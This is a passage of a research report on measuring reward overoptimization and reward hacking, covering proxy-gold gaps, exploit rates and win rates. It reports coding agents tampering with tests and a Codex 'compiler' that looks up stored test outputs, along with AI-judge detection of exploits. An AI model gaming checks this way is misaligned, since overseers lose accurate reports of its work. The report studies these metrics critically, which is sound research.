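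The same inequalities connect the gap to regret. The first expression exceeds the second by μ(j) − μ(i), which is the regret against the best available option. When estimates are unbiased, the second expression also averages at least zero, so the average gap is at least as large as the average regret. The gap and the regret can still move in different directions. In the next table, the three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the last column is calculated from the same set-up.

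| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

As the options move apart, disappointment falls steadily, while regret rises and then falls. The disappointment figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). A simulation error had made disappointment look much smaller in the original paper, which gave 0.22 for a separation of 1. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the two quantities in the same way, since minimizing regret requires identifying the best option but not knowing how good it is.

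Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers surprisingly high estimates. In the earlier noise calculation with 100 answers, the right correction is to halve the proxy scores. This removes the average gap but leaves regret unchanged.

A gap can also arise without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a model predicts the outcome of a treatment that can take any level from 0 to 1. The model is accurate and calibrated on historical data, but its predictions lead to choosing level 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the best level is really 0.9, the predicted outcome at level 1 is 95% of the best possible outcome. Testing the model on more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because optimization moves every decision to a point where the model is badly wrong.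 A gap that remains after correcting for noise is therefore more worrying, since it suggests that the proxy fails on the answers the optimized policy gives.

### Large gaps alongside real gains

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the optimizer's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The model proposes several rewrites, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The score on this set is the proxy reward, and accuracy on 600 held-out questions is the gold reward. Both are percentages of correct answers, so they already share a scale, like pass rates on visible and hidden software tests.

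In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the final proxy score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, on two classification tasks (TREC and Banking77) and on school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows GEPA's gains in percentage points with 16 selection questions.

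| Task | Gain on selection questions | Gain on held-out questions | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 7.1 |

The largest overstatement accompanied the largest real gain. The smallest accompanied the only loss, though a loss of 0.9 points may be noise.

Using more selection questions can shrink the gap without improving the system. In longer GEPA runs on TREC, going from 16 to 256 selection questions reduced the overstatement from 26.5 points to −1.9, while the held-out gain barely changed, from 18.5 to 19.0. In the simpler loops, however, a larger selection set also led to larger real gains on TREC.

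### Subtracting the starting gap

Wahi keeps the sign of the gap and also suggests reporting how much it has grown since the starting policy. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant c. The gap is c for every policy, but the proxy ranks all answers correctly and best-of-n can't make the model worse. Subtracting the starting policy's gap gives zero, as it should. Gao and colleagues' recentring has the same effect, and so does Hu and Tang's overstatement measure, which compares gains rather than final scores.

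Wahi's numerical example has five possible answers, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor answers. Proxy B gives 0.9 to the most common answer, whose true reward is 0. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. With thousands of draws, best-of-n almost always returns the answer that the proxy rates highest, which leads to these results:

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
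| Gap at the start | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gap at the end | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Growth in the gap | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Drop from peak | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Harm | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The final gap is the same for both proxies. Proxy A looks about twice as bad as proxy B when measured by either growth in the gap or drop from peak, but B did more harm. Under proxy A, best-of-n raised true reward to 0.68 before lowering it below its starting value, while under proxy B true reward fell from the beginning.

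Wahi also distinguishes the largest gap that any allowed policy could have, the gap of the policy that optimization finds, and the largest fall in true reward during optimization. For proxy A, these are 0.90, 0.53 and 0.27 when the optimizer gradually shifts probability towards high-scoring answers instead of using best-of-n. A policy that always gives the most overrated answer has the largest possible gap, but this optimizer still spread its probability over three answers at the strongest setting in the example.

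Wahi advises reporting proxy and true reward separately, whichever version of the gap a paper uses. A gap of 0.3 could mean a proxy reward of 1.0 and a gold reward of 0.7, or a proxy reward of 0.3 and a gold reward of 0. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting a solution as a hack only if its proxy reward is above one threshold and its gold reward is below another. In Wahi's defect-finding case, a gap would mean little, because the judge's pass rate and the system's precision measure different things.

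### Defining hacking by the gap

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) says reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward for some action in some state is much higher than the true reward. Under this definition, true reward doesn't have to fall, whereas the definition in the survey by Wang and colleagues requires optimization to degrade it. Singha evaluates trained agents by their "alignment gap", the absolute difference between total proxy reward and total true reward.

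One experiment uses a small grid with a trap that earns proxy reward but counts against the true objective. Singha's method gives less weight to rewards when the agent's value estimates disagree or when simulated human annotators disagree.

| Agent | Proxy return | True return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.8 | −19.8 | 77.6 |
| Singha's method | 9.1 | −4.0 | 13.1 |

Singha reports a final gap of 3.2 and a reduction of 96%, but the average returns differ by 13.1, which makes the reduction 83%. Averaging the absolute gap over individual runs can't explain the discrepancy, because that average would be at least 13.1.

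The new agent improved and almost stopped visiting the trap, but only 15.8 points of the 64.5-point reduction in the gap came from a higher true return. The other 48.7 came from a lower proxy return. An agent that earned nothing on either score would have a gap of zero, the best possible value. Taking the absolute value of the gap also penalizes a proxy for underrating a good policy, which is a different problem from exploitation.

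### When to stop trusting the proxy

The gap is most useful as a check on the proxy. The change in gold reward equals the change in proxy reward minus the change in the gap. If proxy reward rises by 1.0 while the gap grows by 0.6, gold reward has risen by 0.4. Gold reward stops improving when the gap grows as fast as proxy reward, and falls when the gap grows faster. Rescaling the proxy changes the size of the gap but not whether gold reward is rising, flat or falling. When the gap starts to grow as fast as proxy reward, developers should stop using the proxy to choose between checkpoints, and either retrain it or collect fresh labels.

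KL divergence gives a weak limit on how much the gap can grow. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows that the gap can grow by at most M√(KL/2). This limit is half of M at 0.5 nats and M at 2 nats. The gap can't grow by more than M anyway, so the limit becomes useless at 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 19.

Developers can instead estimate the gap from a small number of fresh evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. With these fresh scores, the reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its typical error (the root mean square) was 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 without them. Even 5.7 points is about the size of a typical gain in these loops. Testing on 64 questions can therefore reveal an overstatement of 15 points, but confirming a real gain of a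 few points would take a few hundred questions.

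## Counting exploits in coding and reasoning tasks

When a program can check a model's answer, the proxy is often all or nothing, as when code either passes its tests or fails. Instead of plotting a gold curve, many researchers who study such tasks report an exploit rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gains proxy reward through a loophole.

This is partly because reward models and tests make different kinds of errors. A reward model is slightly wrong about nearly every answer, so its errors show up mainly in averages. A set of tests may be right about most answers and badly wrong about a few, and someone reading the code can often see that an answer used a loophole. Outsiders who study a commercial coding agent also lack the starting policy and checkpoints needed to draw a curve, but they can read transcripts of its attempts. Exploits may also matter in themselves. *Designing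 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites evidence that models that learn simple hacks can move on to more complex ones.

An exploit rate, however, doesn't compare the model with a reference policy. It describes how the model got its reward, not whether the model's work is better or worse than before.

### Exploits with and without damage

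Exploits and true results can combine in four ways. "Better" and "worse" here mean compared with an earlier version of the same system.

| | True result better | True result worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | An agent tampers with its tests but also solves a task it used to fail | A "compiler" that memorizes test answers replaces one that partly worked |
| No exploit | An agent turns a bare template into a partly working compiler | A Wordle player gets worse on both the proxy and the true score |

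Papers differ on whether tampering counts when the answer is correct. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts it, because the agents' rules forbid changing tests regardless of the outcome. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, records separately whether an exploit was present and whether it could plausibly have changed the reward. It treats weakening a hidden test as an exploit that is present but ineffective, because the grading program overwrites the changed file.

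*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the single search by the coding agent Codex that produced both compilers in the table. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected by visible score, so it kept the lookup table, and true performance dropped by 43 points. But harm was probably zero, because the search had started from a template that couldn't compile anything.

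The Wordle player comes from *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study. Its author trained a language model on whichever of its own games scored highest on a flawed proxy. The proxy score still fell, from 0.391 to 0.365, and the true score fell from 0.253 to 0.172. Counting exploits would not reveal any problem with this model.

### Visible and hidden tests

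Hidden tests are a common way to find exploits automatically. SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and an average of 59 tests, each of which checks one feature. Another 93 tests, on average, stay hidden and combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

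gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

This is the proxy-gold gap, with pass rates as the two scores.

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search strategies. Codex had its best hidden score with a tree search, and its largest gap with a strategy that always keeps the version with the best visible score. OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, showed the reverse pattern. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

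Ordinary bugs can produce a positive gap, because the hidden tests are harder than the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a positive gap reflects an agent gaming the proxy. If a program with no exploits handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of hidden tests that combine five features. Its gap is 18 points. Larger programs usually have more features to combine, so bugs alone could make the gap grow with size.

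Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, and what they found supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and many more programs had features that worked separately but failed together. They say that such failures are not deliberate hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking.

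An even clearer case is a C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, but it can't have exploited the visible tests because nobody had optimized it against them. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, and the tests used in its development had contained only valid ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking of those earlier tests, but one could equally call it an untested requirement.

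A gap of zero isn't reassuring either. On the same compiler task, autonomous agents had gaps ranging from 0 to 99 points, and the zeros came from compilers that didn't work.

Changing the visible tests also changes the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task and rose by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap can fall because the hidden score rose, or only because harder visible tests lowered the visible score. The database task has 11 hidden tests, so a change of 26 points equals about three tests.

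### Hacking Rate and Hacking Gap

The terms "Hacking Rate" and "Hacking Gap" come from an earlier paper by the same team, which appears as an appendix to SpecBench. It defines both in words. With P for the proxy score, T for the true score, and 0 and 1 for before and after optimization, they amount to

Hacking Rate = optimizations in which P improved but T did not / all optimizations

Hacking Gap = (P₁ − P₀)/P₀ − (T₁ − T₀)/T₀

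The experiments covered 43 GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and 10 algorithm problems. For the kernels, the proxy was the kernel's own speed, and the true score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. For the algorithm problems, the proxy was the score on a limited set of test cases, and the true score came from the full hidden set.

| Model | Kernels: rate | Kernels: gap | Algorithms: rate | Algorithms: gap |
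|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders on the kernels. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average gap, while Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often and had the smallest. The differences in gap are within the margins of error, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

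Both measures can also count honest work as hacking. Suppose an agent makes a kernel 1.5 times as fast, and the kernel accounts for 2% of a model's training time. Training becomes 1.007 times as fast, so the Hacking Gap is 0.49, even though the agent did what it was asked to do. If speed measurements have a random error of 1%, about one such kernel in four will appear not to speed up training and will count towards the Hacking Rate. The Hacking Rate also counts a true score that stayed the same no differently from one that collapsed.

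The share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain but no true gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of this rise is expected, because an optimization can't count as a hack until its proxy score has improved. The rate would have grown as more agents found proxy gains, even if the agents had become no more prone to hacking.

### What an exploit rate is a share of

Exploit rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different denominators. Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and 300 of the 1,000 attempts pass the visible tests. Of these 300, 60 pass only because of an exploit, and another 20 involve tampering but are correct. A further 40 attempts involve tampering but fail the tests. The 60 successful exploits are spread over 30 tasks.

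| What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any tampering | All attempts | 12% |
| Passing only through an exploit | All attempts | 6% |
| Passing only through an exploit | Attempts that pass the visible tests | 20% |
| Tasks with at least one such pass | All tasks | 30% |

Khalifa and colleagues divide by the number of attempts that pass the visible tests. They argue that a model which fails every test would otherwise get a hacking rate of zero, even though it had given no evidence of resisting hacks. Their choice suits someone who wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be fake. But the rate also depends on the model's ability to solve tasks honestly. If the agent above had only 60 other passing attempts instead of 240, its rate would rise from 20% to 50% with no additional exploits.

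*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures the hacking rate over whole trajectories, in which an agent may play several games in a row and remember the earlier ones. An agent with an independent 2% chance of hacking each game would hack at least once in 18% of ten-game trajectories. The paper also reports a "hack-free win rate", the share of games won among those without a hack, as a measure of honest ability. This can overstate honest ability if agents hack mainly when they are losing. Suppose half the games are easy and the agent wins them all honestly, but it hacks every hard game and would win only 10% of those honestly. Its hack-free win rate is 100%, but it would win 55% of games if it never hacked.

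The mix of tasks also affects the hacking rate. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 problems with clear instructions and 9 with ambiguous ones. Hacking was far more common on the ambiguous problems, though with only 9 of them, a single problem changes the rate by 11 percentage points. They sensibly report the two groups separately, since a pooled rate would depend mostly on how many ambiguous problems the benchmark included. Hacking generally fell as agents solved more problems, but they couldn't rule out that it had merely moved to harder tasks.

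Detection errors distort all of these rates, especially low ones. One AI judge that Wong and colleagues tested on coding answers caught 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. If the true exploit rate were 1%, this judge would flag about 4% of answers, and most of those would contain no exploit. If the true rate were 30%, it would flag 23%. Subtracting 3.5 points from the flagged rate and dividing by 0.638, the difference between the judge's flagging rates for exploits and other answers, recovers the true rate if the judge's error rates are the same on new answers as on the tested ones.

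### Training without the loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems in an environment where its code could interfere with the check on its answer. They also ran the same training with that loophole closed, a control that most exploit counts lack.

The team published a first benchmark of this environment in December 2025, as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The benchmark used three training runs per method. The starting model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of answers. After training with the loophole, 79% of answers were successful exploits with incorrect code, and another 14% interfered with the check but had correct code. In the control, the exploit rate stayed at about zero, so this training doesn't produce exploits unless they are rewarded.

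Training that produced a 79% exploit rate may have done no harm relative to the starting policy, because the model may not have become worse at producing correct code. The starting model solved about 12% of the test problems. After training, between 14% and 21% of the model's answers were correct, where the upper figure assumes that every answer without an exploit was correct.

The control shows what that comparison misses, because the change from the starting policy has two parts:

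final − start = (control − start) + (final − control)

The first part is what the training method achieves without the loophole, and the second is the loophole's effect. The table shows two invented cases, with accuracy in percent.

| Case | Start | Control | Trained with loophole | Change from start | Cost of loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 14 | +2 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

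In case 1 there is no harm, but the loophole prevented most of the improvement from training. In case 2 the model got worse, but closing the loophole wouldn't have helped, because the training method caused the decline. Someone who compared the trained model only with the starting policy would wrongly blame the loophole in case 2 and miss its effect in case 1.

The 2026 experiments, with ten runs per method, include a result close to case 1. When an AI judge penalized suspected exploits, the trained model solved 12.7% of problems with the loophole closed, slightly more than the starting model but far less than the control.

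The control isn't an upper limit on performance. In the first benchmark, some models trained with the loophole and a perfect detector, which either penalized exploits or removed them from the training data, solved more problems than the control did. This surprised the team, who had no firm explanation. The control also requires knowing the loophole and being able to close it, which is easy when the experimenters built it but not in a commercial training environment with unknown flaws. Accuracy with the loophole closed measures what a model can still do, which may differ from what it does when the loophole is open.

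Even with a good control, three runs can be too few. Removing every confirmed exploit from the training data prevented hacking in all three runs of the first benchmark, but failed in four of the ten later runs. If the true failure rate is 40%, all three runs will succeed 22% of the time. The failures also show that tampering with the check can be harmful even when the answer is correct. The detector removed only exploits with incorrect code, so correct answers that tampered with the check kept earning reward. The model learned to tamper, and in those four runs it went on to produce full exploits.

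### Two small testbeds

Two small 2026 studies by the researcher who built the Wordle testbed show that results can depend heavily on the true score. Both used a half-billion-parameter language model and mostly one training run per setting, so their numbers are illustrations rather than reliable estimates.

In the earlier experiment, the model solved school mathematics problems and had to put its final answer between tags. When the reward depended only on the tags, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The model did what was rewarded without tampering with anything, so someone looking for exploits might find none, even though the harm was 0.203.

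That accuracy figure depends on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. The author compared three such programs with an AI judge on 500 answers.

| Extractor accepts the right number if it is | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 70% | 96% |
| The last number in the text | 96% | 91% |
| Between the tags | 96% | 31% |

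The fall in accuracy to 0.025 was measured by taking the last number in each response as the answer. If real accuracy had not changed, this method would have had to go from missing 9% of correct answers to missing about 90%. That is unlikely, so most of the fall is probably real. But the 9% figure apparently comes from the untrained model's answers, and training on format could have changed where the last number appears.

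The choice of extractor matters more in the other runs. When the reward accepted the right number anywhere in the text, accuracy measured by the last number in the response rose from 25.8% to 33.5%, while correct formatting fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. The tag extractor could therefore have credited at most 6.2% of the final answers, compared with 10% for the untrained model in a similar run, so training would appear to have lowered accuracy by that measure.

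In a third run, the reward required the right number between the tags. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but the share of correctly formatted answers also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among those answers, accuracy rose only from 24% to 30%. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from using the tags more often.

The later study uses Wordle, a game in which players guess a secret word and learn which letters are right. The proxy gave more reward for right letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place. The true score was higher the sooner the player found the word. Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy through reinforcement learning failed. In the sixth, the model began to drag out its games, from about five turns to six, but by the end of training they took fewer than four. Counting exploits only at the end of training would have missed this phase.

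The author then trained hacking policies to imitate a scripted player that exploited the proxy. One reached a proxy score of 0.521 with a true score of only 0.047. A benign policy, trained on more examples of good play, had nearly the same proxy score, 0.516, but a true score of 0.527, so the proxy score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Another hacking policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the starting policy, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer. This is harm only if speed matters. The fall may also be partly noise, since an earlier candidate's larger fall of 0.051 practically disappeared in two repeat runs. The later comparison is more precise because both policies played the same 200 secret words, but it comes from a single training run.

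The author also tested whether logs of an older policy's games could reveal hacking without running the new policy. The method reweights the logged games to resemble the new policy's play and calculates the share that still effectively counts. This share was 0.00 for all three hacking policies tested, but it was also low for the benign improver (0.03) and the degraded player (0.12) from the earlier table. A low share therefore shows that a policy plays very differently from the old one, but it is weak evidence that the policy is hacking.

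A second signal, the share of moves that the old policy would almost never make, separated the groups better. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies, 0.12 for the degraded one and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. But these hackers all learned from scripted players built around the same proxy, and the test could miss an exploit that used only familiar moves.

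## Win rates

A win rate compares two policies, unlike an exploit rate, which describes one model. The experimenter gives both policies the same prompts and asks a judge, either a person or a language model, which answer is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons a policy wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Language model judges can favour an answer because of its position, so careful experimenters show each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

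Win rates are popular because they don't require a gold reward model and are easy to understand. But they are noisy, and with 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Choosing the opponent

A win rate against the starting policy tests for harm, since a result below 50% means that the judge usually prefers the model as it was before training. A win rate against the best checkpoint of the same run tests for a drop from the peak, and a win rate against the best available answer, such as the one with the highest gold score in a large pool, tests for regret. Many papers instead compare against fixed human-written answers, which doesn't directly test for any of the three.

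The earlier formula for the probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^−(difference in reward)), is the Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives the win rates that the three invented runs from the start of the report would have if every answer from a policy had that policy's average gold reward. The weak human answers have a gold reward of −1.0 and the strong ones 0.8.

| Policy | Against the start | Against its own peak | Against the best policy | Against weak human answers | Against strong human answers |
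|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | – | 12% | 73% | 31% |
| Run A | 60% | 35% | 17% | 80% | 40% |
| Run B | 43% | 21% | 9% | 67% | 25% |
| Run C | 57% | 50% | 15% | 79% | 38% |

Run B ended worse than it began, yet it beats the weak human answers two times out of three. Run A improved on its starting policy but loses most comparisons with the strong human answers. Readers can see harm in the last two columns only if they also have the starting policy's row.

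In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early demonstration of RLHF, people compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' own writers. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. The 43% means that the larger model's summaries were somewhat worse than the human ones, not that training had damaged the model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the smaller model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the larger one.

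### Overoptimization without a reward model

The main overoptimization study based on win rates, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), also uses fixed human answers. It examines methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

These methods rely on a known result about RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the starting policy, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Any policy π therefore implies a reward function, and training can fit this implied reward directly to people's comparisons. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

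m = β log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

The three methods in the study penalize a small margin, m, differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes log(1 + e^−m), so a larger margin always lowers the loss. SLiC minimizes 1 − m until the margin reaches 1. IPO minimizes (m − 1)², which also penalizes margins above 1.

Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the dataset's summaries, presented in random order. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three training methods. When β allowed models to move far from their starting point, most of the largest ones did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest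 models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

A policy trained with DPO can overoptimize even without a proxy to exploit, because the loss depends only on answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start. One annotator preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each of them 1% and the unrated answer 98%.

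For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the implied reward ranked pairs of answers had almost no relationship to the win rate, so it is not a useful warning of the decline. Penalizing length while training the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but win rates still rose and then fell, so length is not the only thing these methods exploit. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the penalty may have made overoptimization worse.

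### What the curves show about harm

The falling curves are evidence of a drop from the peak, but not of harm. The text doesn't give the starting policy's win rate, and 50% is no substitute for it. Suppose a run peaks at 60% and ends at 40%. Training has still helped if the starting policy wins 30% against the same human summaries, but it has done harm if the starting policy wins 45%.

The fitted law can't settle this question. Rafailov and colleagues replaced gold reward with win rate in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d). Here d is the square root of KL divergence and β is a fitted coefficient. The formula had half the error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the square-root scale than for the logarithm.

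The formula also means something different for win rates. It gives the starting policy, at d = 0, a win rate of 0%, although that policy presumably wins some comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' version, the curve's return to zero at e times the peak's distance means that the policy is back at its starting level, whereas with win rates it means that the policy loses every comparison. Adding the starting policy's win rate as a constant would restore the original meaning.

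The size of any one drop is also uncertain. The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so the true peak may have been earlier and higher. Each setting had only one training run, and the difference between two win rates on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points if their errors are independent. The pattern is much more convincing than any single curve because it appeared across 63 combinations of method, model size and β, and again with another model on a dataset of conversations.

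*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports actual win rates for the same summarization task, averaged over three training runs. It compares DPO with χPO, a variant that adds a χ² penalty, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
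| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The paper's main text identifies the opponent only as "a baseline". DPO's 38.0% win rate is clear evidence of harm if that baseline is the starting policy, but it could still be an improvement if the baseline is a set of human summaries. DPO's 0.5% win rate almost certainly reflects harm in either case, since a model already trained to summarize would be very unlikely to lose 199 of 200 comparisons.

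### High win rates hide degradation

A win rate can't go above 100%, so a policy far ahead of its opponent can lose a lot of quality with little effect on its win rate.

| Reward above the opponent | Win rate | Points lost if reward falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |

A policy's win rate drops by about 3 percentage points when its lead over the opponent falls from 4 units to 3, and by about 23 points when the lead falls from 1 unit to 0. With 256 prompts per policy, the first drop is 1.9 standard errors and could be noise, but the second is 5.5 standard errors.

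Win rates also compress reward differences near zero. In the table of DPO results, the win rate at the lower β fell by only 2.9 points between two and four epochs, from 3.4% to 0.5%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a fall of about 1.9 units of reward. At the higher β, the win rate fell much further, from 55.8% to 38.0%, but that is only about 0.7 units. Converting win rates to reward differences undoes the compression, but it doesn't remove the noise in an estimate like 0.5%, which is based on very few wins.

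A common opponent works better when it is closer in strength to the models being compared. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the common opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 difficult prompts. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. A comparison of two models is informative only if they get different verdicts against the common opponent. This happened in 45% of cases with o3 and in 61% with o3 Mini, the best choice.

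An experimenter needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model does better on 55% of them. This requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the opponent and about 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. The choice of opponent affected the final ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

In an overoptimization experiment, the starting policy is a good opponent early on, when the trained policy is still close to it in quality. If the trained policy improves a great deal, its win rate against the starting policy can stay above 90% through a serious later decline. Only a comparison with the peak checkpoint will make that decline obvious.

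### When win rate and mean reward disagree

A win rate measures how often a policy wins, not by how much. Suppose a trained policy beats its starting policy by 0.1 in gold reward on 70% of prompts and loses by 1.0 on the other 30%. If the judge always picks the answer with the higher gold reward, the win rate is 70%. But the average change in gold reward is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.23, so the policy looks successful by win rate and harmful by average gold reward.

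Whether the win rate and average reward disagree depends partly on the judge. If the judge instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula, it picks the slightly better answer only 52% of the time and the much worse one 27% of the time, so the win rate is 45% and, like the mean, shows that the policy got worse. A more consistent judge can therefore make win rates a worse guide to average reward. Even a Bradley–Terry judge gives little weight to extreme losses. A policy that wins by 1 on 90% of prompts and loses by 10 on the rest has a win rate of 66%, although its average reward falls by 0.1.

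A defender of win rates can reply that the mean depends on arbitrary units, while people actually express preferences. In the 70% example, suppose the policy's answers score 1.1 or 0 and the starting policy's always score 1.0. Relabelling 1.1 as 1.5 leaves the order of the answers and the 70% win rate unchanged, but the average change goes from −0.23 to +0.05.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a formal version of this reply. They require an evaluation to satisfy two conditions. When each policy has only one possible answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's answer. When there are many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions are averages of h(p), where p is the probability of winning a comparison and h is any increasing function.

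The ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p. Using the log-odds, h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), gives the difference in mean reward if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumption is demanding. It requires, for example, that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 77.8% of the time.

The theorem therefore supports basing evaluation on preferences, but it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary win rate to mean reward where the Bradley–Terry formula holds. The choice of h sets how much a near-certain loss counts compared with a narrow one, and the data can't show which h is right. Counting every loss equally may be fine for a summarizer, but when a model gives medical advice, a few terrible answers matter more than many slightly better ones, so the mean is the safer measure. Reporting the average size of wins and losses alongside the win rate lets readers see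 whether the choice matters.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

We have assumed so far that the judge is right about which answer is better, apart from random variation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including several from 2026. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the answer pairs for which the experts had a preference.

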